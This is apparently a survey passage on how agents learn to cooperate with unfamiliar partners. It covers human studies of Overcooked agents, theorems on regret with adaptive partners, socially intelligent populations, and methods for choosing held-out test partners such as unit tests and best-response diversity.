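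Each of 66 people played one two-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Agent | Average reward | People who ranked it first | Overall rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 (72.7%) | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 (12.1%) | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 (15.2%) | 3.45 |

This is strong evidence that people prefer PIP in this game, but weak evidence about which partners to train with, because people played only with the complete agent. Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately with artificial partners, in the most open of their four kitchens. GAMMA scored 163. Adding only the new generator raised this to 182, adding only the predictions to 183, and adding both to 249. Better partners therefore seem to help mainly when the ego agent can also keep track of what its partner is doing.

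In another test in the same kitchen, the ego agents trained and played with a full view. PIP scored 256, GAMMA 143 and GOAT 103, so PIP's lead doesn't depend on the partner being out of sight. The study doesn't show whether human-like partners are better than artificial ones, because all three methods learned their partner models from MEP agents, without human games.

Comparing GOAT with GAMMA is more informative because the two agents differ only in how they choose codes. GOAT's search for weaknesses brought little benefit here. People scored slightly more with GOAT but rated it lower than GAMMA in all six survey categories. With artificial partners, GOAT did clearly better in one ring-shaped burrito kitchen, about the same in the other three, and worse in a version of Overcooked with restricted views and in a mining game. Its 38% lead in Multi-Strategy Counter may therefore be specific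 to that kitchen.

### When the partner is another machine

Limiting partners to human-like behaviour makes sense for an agent that will work with people, but an agent that will work with other AI systems needs partners that resemble those systems, which may behave in ways no person could. In Lunar Lander, people pressed the side thrusters about once a second, while agents without human limits pressed them six times a second. A filter for human-like behaviour would remove such agents from the population, even though a future partner might well act like them.

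Training with human-like partners does not necessarily make an agent worse at cooperating with machines. Simmons and colleagues' ego agent did about as well with unfamiliar artificial partners as agents trained with PBT or FCP. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained using GAMMA with both MEP and human games did better with new self-play agents than an agent trained only with a human clone. However, the artificial partners in these tests all came from standard reinforcement learning methods. An AI system from another company could follow a convention that neither people nor these agents use, and an agent would probably find that harder to get used to than a machine's fast reactions.

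PopGen's partners may be more useful for this purpose than for imitating people. Chirra and colleagues' coding agents also play by writing programs, and if future partners work in a similar way, a population written by language models is a sample of those partners. The population would need programs from several companies' models, since one model may keep producing programs based on the same few ideas.

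Requiring partners to resemble people has also served as a rough safeguard against saboteurs, because people are assumed to be usually trying to help. Designers can't assume this of an unfamiliar AI system, even if it is a plausible future partner. They would still need a separate check, such as ROTATE's competence reward or Lauffer and colleagues' rationality constraint, to distinguish a system with unusual habits from one that nobody could work with.

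## Cooperating with partners that learn: what can be guaranteed

Nearly all the partners discussed so far had finished learning before they met the ego agent. A person, or an AI system that keeps learning after deployment, adapts to the ego agent while the ego agent is still learning how that partner behaves. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with such a partner, even one that forgives every mistake, unless the designer assumes more about how the partner adapts.

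Their setting is a *repeated matrix game*. In each round, two players choose actions at the same time and receive payoffs from a table, and the game never ends. The ego agent knows the table and sees the partner's actions, but doesn't know the partner's policy. Either player's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a learning algorithm counts as a policy. The ego agent's score is its long-run average payoff per round, so a bad start doesn't lower the score if the agent recovers.

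### A mistake that cannot be undone

The problem appears even in a game where the ego agent has two actions and its partner has three. The table gives the ego agent's payoffs.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose there are two possible partners. The A-partner plays X as long as the ego agent plays A, but switches to Z forever once the ego agent plays B. The B-partner plays Y as long as the ego agent plays B, but switches to Z forever once the ego agent plays A. Game theorists call such a policy a *grim trigger*.

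An ego agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 in every round, but one that doesn't know has to guess in the first round. If it plays A with probability p and then sticks to its choice, its long-run average is 1 + p with the A-partner and 2 − p with the B-partner. The lower of these is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 3/2, and no other policy can guarantee more than that with both partners. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point in every later round, whereas in the game with partners C, D and E it lost one round out of ten.

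Grim triggers are plausible in a cooperative setting, though Loftin and Oliehoek concede that they may seem unrealistic. A partner might well retreat to a safe action like Z when its teammate doesn't behave as expected, and then stay there.

They measure the loss by *adaptive regret*:

max over e in E of V(e, σ) − V(π, σ)

Here V is the long-run average payoff, π is the ego agent's policy, σ is the partner's, and E is a finite set of simple alternatives, such as always playing A and always playing B. Adaptive regret accounts for how the partner would have reacted to each alternative. The more common measure, *external regret*, holds the partner's actions fixed.

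External regret and adaptive regret can differ a lot. Suppose the ego agent always plays B with the A-partner. From the second round on, the partner plays Z, and A and B earn the same against Z, so the agent's external regret per round shrinks to zero. But its adaptive regret per round is 1, because always playing A would have earned 2 per round instead of 1.

### Flexible and forgiving partners

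One way to rule out grim triggers is to require partners to be *flexible*. If the ego agent plays one of its simple alternatives, e, for s rounds, its average payoff over those rounds must be close to a fixed value μ. The expected error can be at most

c / s^r

with r above 1/4, and the constants must be the same whatever happened earlier. The ego agent can then try each alternative for long enough to trust the result. The strategic experts algorithm, which dates from 2003, does this with longer and longer trials, and has no adaptive regret with any flexible partner.

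This condition excludes some ordinary learners. In *fictitious play*, a player counts how often its partner has taken each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose a partner with the same payoffs as the ego agent learns this way, and the ego agent has played A for 100 rounds. If the ego agent now switches to B, the partner keeps playing X until the counts for A and B are equal, so the ego agent earns nothing for about 100 rounds. After that, the partner plays Y and the ego agent earns 2 per round for as long as it keeps playing B. After a million rounds of A, the wait would be about a million rounds. No fixed trial length is long enough for every history, so fictitious play isn't flexible.

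Early mistakes with such a partner do no lasting harm, though, because it always adapts eventually. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner *open-ended* if each of the ego agent's alternatives has the same long-run value after every history. They prove that every flexible partner is open-ended, and that fictitious play is open-ended in every fully cooperative matrix game when the alternatives are fixed actions. Grim triggers are not open-ended, because always playing A is worth 2 to the ego agent at the start of a game with the A-partner but only 1 after the agent has played B once.

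### Why forgiveness is not enough

The impossibility theorem uses a version of the lever game with N levers, where the ego agent earns 1 for any match and 0 otherwise. The alternatives in E are to pull the same lever every time. For any learning algorithm, N of at least 3, and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, there is an open-ended partner with whom the algorithm's adaptive regret is at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

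δ can be as close to zero as the designer of the partner likes. The guaranteed regret is then about 0.06 with three levers, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred, in a game where the highest possible payoff is 1.

The proof constructs a partner to defeat each kind of algorithm.

Some algorithms explore and then commit to one lever. With N levers, the ego agent must settle on at least one of them with a probability of at most 1/N, and the partner chooses such a lever in advance. The partner pulls levers at random until the ego agent has almost certainly committed. After that, it pulls the chosen lever whenever the ego agent pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. The ego agent has probably committed to a different lever, which matches the partner's random pulls only once in N rounds on average. Switching to the chosen lever would still earn it 1 per round, but it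 no longer explores. Its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ, or about 0.8 with ten levers.

Other algorithms never stop exploring. Whenever the ego agent switches to a new lever, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to stay with it, pulls levers at random for that long, and then starts matching the agent's choice. The agent would eventually earn 1 per round by staying with any lever, but it nearly always switches before the matching starts. The partner chooses its waiting times so that the agent's chance of outlasting it falls with each switch, which keeps the total probability that the agent ever does so below δ. Regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ, or about 0.9 with ten levers.

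An algorithm could also decide at random whether to commit. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when its partner plays at random. With ten levers and δ close to zero, one of the two partners produces a regret of at least 0.8 − γ and the other at least 0.9γ. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when γ is about 0.42, where it is still about 0.38. The theorem's figure of 0.32 is lower because Loftin and Oliehoek simplify the formula.

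In this mixed case, the partner may not be computable. To predict when the ego agent will switch, the partner has to simulate it further and further ahead until a switch becomes likely enough. If the agent may have committed for good, the simulation might never finish. It is therefore still unknown whether some algorithm can avoid adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner. Even so, there is little reason for optimism about existing methods, since Loftin and Oliehoek point out that most learning algorithms in the literature either always commit or never stop exploring. The strategic experts algorithm never stops exploring, so a computable partner can defeat it.

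Excusing the ego agent's early mistakes does not help either. *Open-ended regret* compares the agent with what each alternative could still earn after the worst possible history. An agent that earns 3/2 with the A-partner has an open-ended regret of −1/2, because no alternative can earn more than 1 once the partner has switched to Z. But with the partners in the proof, each alternative can still earn as much after any history as it could from the start, so the two kinds of regret are equal and the same bound applies.

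A more serious objection is that nobody would behave like these partners. They are built to defeat one particular algorithm, and if the two players share the reward, they give up their own payoff by pulling levers at random. Loftin and Oliehoek put no restriction on the partner's motives. Still, the partner that outwaits the ego agent would be hard to exclude with the earlier tests of good faith. At any point in the game, a teammate that stayed with one lever would eventually earn the maximum. Over an unlimited number of rounds, this partner is therefore competent everywhere and a best response to some teammate.

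### Partners with limited memory

If partners cause trouble by taking the whole history into account, an obvious remedy is to assume that they forget. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies this assumption in games with several states, played over many episodes. It uses *policy regret*, which resembles adaptive regret but adds up the losses over a finite number of episodes, T. The partner, which the paper calls an adversary, chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policies up to and including that episode.

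With a partner of unlimited memory, policy regret can grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per episode doesn't shrink to zero. Limiting the partner's memory isn't enough to prevent this, because the partner may still change how it responds over time. Even if its way of responding stays the same, the learner may have to try a large share of its own policies. With two actions, four states and five steps per episode, the learner has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million.

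The positive result in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's paper needs a third assumption, that the partner responds similarly to similar policies. Regret then grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode to a tenth. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the theory to games with hidden information, but it still assumes that the partner has limited memory and a fixed way of responding.

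A partner can also respond to a single action forever without a long memory. The A-partner plays Z if, in the previous round, it played Z or the ego agent played B, so one B makes it play Z in every later round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* to prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when the partner remembers only one. Their measure, *repeated policy regret*, is the same as Loftin and Oliehoek's adaptive regret when memory is unlimited.

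Liu and colleagues therefore require memories to fade. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least

1 − γ^(L + 1)

times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1. Older events then matter less and less. One of their algorithms comes with a guarantee for a simplified form of the regret, but in two-player games it needs γ to be at most 1/8. This is extremely restrictive, because the condition also applies to histories with nothing in common. A partner that cooperates 80% of the time after one history would have to cooperate between 77% and 82.5% of the time after every other. Such a partner hardly adapts at all.

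Another of their algorithms has a more useful guarantee, which covers partners that remember a fixed number of rounds, as long as they sometimes act at random and change their policies slowly. A tit-for-tat player that makes a random move one round in ten would qualify. Occasional random moves help because they can end a partner's lasting refusal to cooperate. If the A-partner sometimes played X by accident, it could return to cooperating with an ego agent that had gone back to A.

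### What would count as reasonable adaptation

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the reasons for a partner's behaviour instead of its memory. They sketch two ways to do this.

*Computational rationality* assumes that a partner's policy is no more complicated than it needs to be. A policy is computationally rational if, given the partner's belief about how the ego agent will play, no other policy would earn more and no policy that runs on a smaller machine would earn as much. A partner that is sure the ego agent will always play A has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always playing X takes a smaller machine and earns the same. But if the partner thinks the ego agent is equally likely to stick to A or to B, it has a good reason to adapt, even though adapting takes a larger machine.

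This rule would also exclude the cook who blocks the kitchen unless its teammate opens with a secret move. If the cook expects the secret move, it could cook without checking for it. But the rule depends on what the partner believes, and a strange enough belief can justify strange behaviour.

The other approach limits how many steps of reasoning a partner can use. Level-0 players choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. Level-1 players adapt to level-0 partners, and players at higher levels reason about partners that are themselves adapting. A cap on the level would still allow complicated learners, but it might exclude partners whose behaviour isn't a best response to anything the ego agent could plausibly do.

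Loftin and Oliehoek did not develop a learning algorithm for either kind of partner, so it is unknown whether these restrictions are strong enough to guarantee cooperation.

### From targeted learning to socially intelligent populations

Another option is to name the partners that matter and accept weaker guarantees with the rest. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), proposed three criteria for a learning algorithm:

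- *Targeted optimality*. With any partner from a target set chosen by the designer, the algorithm earns almost as much as a best response.
- *Compatibility*. With a copy of itself, it earns almost as much as in some efficient equilibrium.
- *Safety*. With anyone else, it earns almost as much as it could guarantee against the most hostile opponent.

An *equilibrium* (Nash equilibrium) is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. It is efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for both players. The algorithm must meet the criteria with high probability within a number of rounds that doesn't grow too quickly as the demands become stricter.

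Powers and Shoham proved that their algorithm met all three criteria when the target set contained only *stationary* partners, which use the same action probabilities in every round. In simulations over a wide range of games, it also earned more than the rival algorithms with every type of opponent except a copy of itself. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) cites a later algorithm that meets the criteria for a larger target set, partners with limited memory. But with a learner outside the target set, only safety is guaranteed, which in the game with ten levers is an average payoff of 0.1 per round.

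Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, replaced the designer's list of partners with two conditions on how the partners behave. They call a population *socially intelligent* if its members are:

- *Consistent*. Over T rounds, each member's external regret per round is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whoever it plays with.
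- *Compatible*. When any two members play together, their payoffs are within ε of some efficient equilibrium, again with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Two consistent players might settle on B, since neither would gain by switching alone, but compatible players must settle on A.

Powers and Shoham had already objected to requiring consistency with everyone, because it rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Liu and colleagues give an example where each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round. But each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 against its partner's actual actions. This calculation doesn't account for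 the retaliation that defecting would have provoked. A socially intelligent population therefore excludes tit-for-tat and includes players who defect on each other, since mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise when the players share a reward.

### The secret-code argument

A designer may know that every possible partner comes from some socially intelligent population, but not which one. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek explain why this may not be enough to ensure cooperation at first meeting. Any such population can be modified so that its members open every game with a secret sequence of moves. If the other player gets the sequence wrong, they fall back on some consistent learning algorithm for the rest of the game. In a long enough game, the opening has very little effect on average payoffs, so the modified population is still consistent and compatible.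 But an outsider doesn't know the sequence and gets only the fallback behaviour. Cooperating with every socially intelligent partner is therefore as hard as cooperating with every consistent learner.

The code resembles the handshakes that partners learn in adversarial training, but the members of this population do not aim to harm strangers. When they meet one, they stop relying on their convention and protect their own interests.

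The 2022 impossibility theorem doesn't quite establish that no agent can cooperate with every consistent learner, though Loftin and colleagues (2023) cite it as proof of this. The partners in the theorem's proof aren't consistent. If the ego agent commits to the wrong lever, the partner keeps pulling levers at random forever, whereas a consistent partner that shared the reward would learn to match its choice.

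When the players share a reward and both know the payoffs, consistency is enough for cooperation. The ego agent can choose its half of the best joint action and repeat it every round. A consistent partner then has to respond well in almost every round, with or without a code. The players lose only a modest amount while the partner learns. If it uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm with low external regret, the expected loss over T rounds with N actions is at most √(T ln N / 2). With ten levers, that is at most about 11 points in 100 rounds and 34 points in 1,000.

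The argument has more force when the ego agent doesn't know what its partner wants. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, give each player a private *type*, which determines its payoffs. Their example of a socially intelligent population uses the opening moves to communicate these types:

1. For the first k rounds, each player plays the code for its own type.
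2. If the other player's moves don't fit any code, the player switches to multiplicative weights for the rest of the game.
3. Otherwise, the two play an efficient equilibrium that the population has agreed on for that pair of types.
4. If a player's regret climbs too high, which suggests that the other has broken the agreement, it switches to multiplicative weights.

An outsider that fails the opening may never find out what its partner prefers, because a consistent learner has no reason to reveal it.

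### Learning from the population's past games

An agent that can't guess the code might learn it by watching members of the population play with each other. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok study an agent that has a record of K past games, including both players' types. They judge it by *altruistic regret*, which is the partner's payoff in its least favourable efficient equilibrium minus the payoff it actually gets. The measure reflects the partner's interests, though they expect the two players' interests to align in practical cooperation. This standard is easy to meet in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives zero altruistic regret.

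Records help only if the population is both consistent and compatible. Players that are consistent but not compatible can settle into almost any poor equilibrium, and then even unlimited records contain no example of good cooperation. Players that are compatible but not consistent may punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game, so the agent would have to imitate them perfectly until the end. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, add that a forgiving partner can have the same effect if the game ends before it forgives.

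The opening code alone can require a lot of data. With N actions and k rounds, there are N^(2k) possible openings, because both players move in every round. Suppose each is equally likely, and the agent has seen M of them. With an opening it hasn't seen, it can only guess, and it gets all k moves right with a probability of 1/N^k. The probability of failure is therefore

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k))

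With two actions and five rounds, there are 1,024 openings, and the agent must have seen about 920 of them to keep the probability of failure below 10%. This is a worst case, since a real population's customs would probably be less arbitrary.

If the partner is consistent, however, the agent doesn't have to imitate the population for the whole game. An *imitate-then-commit* policy works as follows:

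1. Use the records to estimate how members of the population act after each possible history. After a history that isn't in the records, act at random.
2. Imitate the population for the first S rounds, and note how often each pair of actions occurs.
3. Pick one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it.
4. Look at the rounds in which the partner took that action, and calculate how often the agent took each of its own actions in them.
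5. Use those frequencies as fixed action probabilities for the rest of the game.

For example, two cooks have to agree on a soup. The agent prefers onion and its partner prefers tomato, and each earns 1 from its favourite soup and 0.5 from the other. The population's custom is to take turns, so the partner averages 0.75 in the imitation phase. The agent then in effect tosses a coin to choose a soup and makes it for the rest of the game. A consistent partner learns to go along with the choice, and its expected payoff is still 0.75. The agent needs the imitation phase because it can't see its partner's payoffs and has to learn from the population's customs which outcomes the partner would accept.

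Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok prove that the expected altruistic regret per round is at most

2δ + d(K) + (2(T − S)/T + 1) × ε

where d(K) is the error that comes from imperfect imitation. It is at most

N^(2(S + 1)) × (number of types) × S² × log K / K

The number of recorded games needed grows exponentially with S, the length of the imitation phase, but not with T, the length of the whole game. This is a big improvement on imitating the population throughout, but the numbers are still enormous. The table shows how many recorded games are enough to bring d(K) down to 0.1 with two actions and two types.

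| Rounds of imitation | Recorded games |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁶⁸ |

The imitation phase can't be very short either, because the theorem assumes that members of the population already cooperate efficiently, on average, within those S rounds. If a three-round code earns nothing and ε is 0.1, the phase has to last about 30 rounds. These amounts of data would be sufficient, but a method that generalised from one history to similar ones could need far less. As it stands, the theorem shows which part of the game is worth imitating but doesn't provide a practical method.

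Çelikok and colleagues apply the same theory to AI assistants based on language models. They imagine a team leader whose assistant keeps sending curt messages and assigning work unfairly, despite repeated corrections. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, and it never learns to ask. Human conversations contain few examples of this, because the colleagues withdraw in response to the assistant's mistakes. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitating human conversations may be the wrong training objective for long collaborations. They support this conclusion with the 2024 bounds and have not tested it on a real assistant.

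The theory also bears on the choice of training partners. Loftin and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers usually build populations to contain varied behaviour, without considering whether the partners can adapt. They suggest training with consistent learners. An ego agent could then discover that keeping its own behaviour fixed sometimes helps a partner to learn, which it cannot discover if its partners never change.

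## Selecting held-out partners for a test set

Regardless of which partners an agent trained with, its published score depends on how researchers chose its test partners. Many teams use whatever partners are available, such as agents from another training run, a model trained to imitate recorded players, or a few scripted agents. Others choose more systematically, either by writing tests by hand or by generating a large pool of partners and calculating which ones to keep.

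### Unit tests for cooks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues wrote their tests by hand. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a *unit test* gives a program one particular input and checks the output. They had first tried pairing agents with people, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample to get clear results. An average score also hides rare failures, which a product with many users will eventually encounter.

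The team developed the tests in four steps:

1. Think of situations that might confuse an agent, either because of the state of the kitchen or because of the partner.
2. Turn each situation into one or two exact positions where any person could see what the agent should do. Drop the situation if the right action is debatable.
3. Make several versions of each position with the players and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent's behaviour can depend on irrelevant details.
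4. Train some agents, watch them, play with them in odd ways, and write new tests for the failures that turn up.

| What the test varies | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
| Kitchen | A plate or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| Kitchen | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Kitchen | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play as normal |
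| Kitchen | The counters are unusually cluttered | Play as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks a dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put it down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Partner, over time | The partner stands still | Take over its jobs |
| Partner, over time | The partner acts at random | Take over its jobs |

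Knott and colleagues checked the tests by running them on a planning program that chooses a task, such as delivering a soup, and then plans how to do it. The program scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the last two, which were supposed to require memory. Since the program has almost no memory, an agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

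The team then used the tests to compare three proposals for training more robust agents. The first trained agents with a better model of a person, made by giving the planning program human-like flaws such as hesitating between tasks. The second trained them with a population of models, and the third started training games from positions in recorded human games. For comparison, the team also measured each agent's average reward with 20 held-out partners, half clones of human players and half planning programs.

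| Change to training | Effect on unit tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start from positions in human games | Better | Unchanged with clones as partners, worse with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Better on kitchen tests, otherwise similar or worse | Almost none |
| Many clones instead of one | Better | Better |
| Many planners instead of one | None or worse | None or worse |
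| Clones and planners instead of clones alone | Little overall | Better |

The first row fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that agents in Overcooked often fail because they are in unfamiliar positions. A designer who looked only at average reward would have rejected the change. The last row suggests that a test set can overstate robustness when its partners resemble the training partners. Mixing clones and planners in training raised the average reward, most likely because the test partners were also a mix of the two, but the unit tests showed no clear gain in robustness.

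No trained agent scored above 65%, so the tests were hard enough to be useful. However, dropping every debatable situation also removes most of those in which the agent's and partner's conventions conflict. For example, if the pot needs one more onion and the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either the onion or a plate, and the better choice depends on the partner's habits. Without such situations in the test set, an agent could pass every test and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar routine.

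### Generating test partners from preferences

Writing good partners by hand takes a lot of work, and somebody has to do it again for every new game. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ZSC-Eval* (2024), generate them by giving each partner its own preferences. The partner's reward at each step is

r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the ordinary reward, φ₁ is 1 if a certain event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Events in Overcooked include picking up an onion, putting an ingredient in the pot, delivering a soup and standing still. No weight can be above 20 or below −20, and at most three can differ from zero. While the partner learns from this reward, a second agent learns alongside it from the ordinary reward and becomes its approximate best response.

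Each delivered soup earns both cooks 20 points. Suppose one cook also loses 20 points whenever it delivers a soup. It then gains nothing from its own deliveries but still gains 20 points from each of its teammate's, so it learns to do other jobs and leave the serving to its teammate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary reward in the formula to discourage sabotage, and they reject any candidate that can't complete a delivery with its best response. Unhelpful partners can still pass. The settings allow a partner to receive a tenth of the ordinary reward, or 2 points per soup, plus 10 points for each plate it takes from the dispenser. That partner might earn more by covering the counters with plates than by helping to serve soup.

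### Choosing a varied subset

The team generated up to 194 candidate partners per kitchen. Testing with all of them would favour agents that work well with the most common type, so the next step is to choose a smaller, more varied set.

Two partners can behave differently and still need the same help, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe each partner by what its best response does. They count how often each event happens when the best response plays with that partner, and these counts form a vector θ. The similarity of two partners is the dot product of their vectors. The *best-response diversity* of a set of partners is the determinant of K, the matrix of their pairwise similarities.

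If two vectors have length 1 and similarity s, the determinant is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

The determinant is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1, so selecting by determinant strongly favors the less similar pair. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two vectors. For larger sets, it is a squared volume, which is zero if any vector is a sum of multiples of the others.

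There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten partners from 194, too many to check, so the team draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to their determinants, and keeps the best set it finds. It then adds an earlier version of each chosen partner that scores about half as much with its best response. The final test sets have 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two.

The choice of events determines which differences between partners the method can detect. Here, the events record what a cook picks up, puts down and delivers, but not which way it walks. A clockwise cook and a counterclockwise cook who do the same jobs could have identical event counts, even though they need different best responses. The determinant would then be zero, and the method would treat one of the two cooks as a duplicate.

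The vectors are also raw counts, so their lengths affect the result. Two busy responses whose vectors have length 20 and 90% similarity give a determinant of 400 × 400 × 0.19 = 30,400. Two slower responses whose vectors have length 10 and 10% similarity give 100 × 100 × 0.99 = 9,900. The method would choose the busy pair, although its members are much more alike. Scaling every vector to length 1 first would avoid this.

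Another way to measure similarity is to let the agents play together. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) group training partners this way in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They swap partners between two pairs of agents and divide the total cross-play return by the total self-play return. If a clockwise pair and a counterclockwise pair each score 200, and both mixed pairs score 20, their similarity is 40/400, or 0.1. This measure detects the difference in direction without anyone having to list it as an event. Like the BRDiv score, though, it makes saboteurs look very different from other agents.

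### What the benchmark found

*Best-response proximity* is the ego agent's return with a partner divided by the return of the partner's approximate best response. A return of 60 points may be good with a weak cook but far below what is possible with an expert. If the best responses to the two cooks earn 80 and 240, the agent scores 0.75 with the weak cook and 0.25 with the expert.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested self-play and six methods for zero-shot coordination, using nine kitchens and three population sizes. The methods performed similarly in two of the best-known kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. The differences were larger in new kitchens where cooks pass ingredients in both directions or share a narrow corridor, and larger still when the cooks could make several kinds of soup. A larger training population clearly helped only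 when there were several soups to make. A method of choosing partners can therefore appear to have no benefit if the test kitchens are too simple.

All the methods came closer to the best possible score with moderately skilled partners than with experts, and adding training partners helped less with experts. The team suspects the training populations contained too few different experts. This complements the earlier FCP results, where adding less skilled partners to training made the biggest difference.

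Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) came first most often, leading in 13 of the 27 combinations of kitchen and population size. MEP led in eight. Like UPD, E3T makes partners by mixing the ego agent's policy with random behaviour. It came fifth or sixth out of seven in 19 combinations, but the team had left out the part of E3T that predicts the partner's actions.

In a football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, self-play scored 0.20 and E3T 0.66. The other five methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping margins of error. The test showed that self-play was inadequate but not which of the five was best.

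### How many partners are enough

A set of 20 partners may still leave out some kind of behaviour that requires a different response. Rahman, Cui and Stone address the question of size by counting the different responses that partners require. A *coverage set* is a set of ego-agent policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. A *minimum coverage set* is one that stops being a coverage set if any policy is removed. An ego agent can cooperate as well as possible with any partner if it can follow every policy in a minimum coverage set and can tell which one its partner requires.

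To teach the agent all these policies, a designer needs at least one training partner for each. If two players score by meeting at any of four corners, the designer needs at least four partners. If the players in Level-Based Foraging have to collect each item together, they can collect three items in six different orders, so the agent has six responses to learn. With eight items, the number of orders rises to 40,320.

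Ni and colleagues use a signalling game in which the number of possible codes grows in the same way. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 codes that give each number its own signal, and each requires Bob to read the signals differently. With six numbers and six signals, there would be 720. As the game grows, a training set can no longer include every code, so Bob has to learn how to work out a new one during play. He can do this because the game reveals the number after each of its 16 rounds.

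More training partners can make learning harder. As Ni and colleagues added Alices, a single Bob trained with all of them struggled and settled on a fixed compromise. A system that identified Alice's code and chose among specialised Bobs did better. Knott and colleagues may have run into the same problem in Overcooked, where training with many planners was no better than with one, perhaps because the planners differed too much.

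Rahman, Cui and Stone's algorithm, L-BRDiv, searches for a chosen number of partner-response pairs. It maximises the total return of the matched pairs, provided that every mismatched pair earns at least a small margin less than both matched pairs its members come from. Each condition has a penalty weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises while the condition fails and falls towards zero once the gap exceeds the margin. BRDiv's fixed weights always reward a lower cross-play score, whereas L-BRDiv stops rewarding further reductions once two partners are different enough. In principle this should also weaken the incentive to sabotage, though the experiments were not designed to test that.

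In a version of the four-corner game where some mismatched choices still earn points, L-BRDiv found all four responses, and BRDiv and LIPO did not. In foraging, L-BRDiv found five of the six orders in three of four training runs and four orders in the remaining run. The designer still has to decide in advance how many partners to generate, usually without knowing how many are needed.

Researchers can also use the theory to check a test set for partners that call for the same best response. For the game with actions A, B and C described earlier, Rahman, Cui and Stone wrote six test partners. Three always play one action, with one partner for each action. The other three each favor a different action, choosing it 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The best response to a partner that usually plays A is the same as to one that always does, and likewise for B and C, so the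 six partners call for only three different responses.

### Test partners in recent papers

Several recent papers have adopted ZSC-Eval's approach. For each kitchen in their burrito game, Yang and colleagues generated 24 candidate partners with different preferences and selected 12 that behaved differently. For a mining game in Melting Pot, they used three official bots that come with the suite. The bots are a more independent test because the team didn't help make them, but three partners can't cover much of the range of possible behavior.

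In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) also chose partners by best-response diversity, using 15 in a kitchen with several recipes and 10 in each of the other kitchens. CooT is an ego agent that reads a record of its last five games with a partner and predicts what a best response would do. The team left out the less skilled versions of the partners, so the results give little evidence of how CooT would do with beginners.

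Others write partners by hand or combine sources. PopGen's tests used four scripted partners per game, and ROTATE's combined scripted partners with trained agents. For language-model agents, a designer can script a teammate through its prompt. Heo and colleagues did this when they told one cook to break agreements or take over other cooks' jobs. Such a teammate is easy to write and can talk, but a prompt doesn't control behaviour as exactly as a program does. The designer has to check how often the teammate follows its prompt, and check again after changing models.

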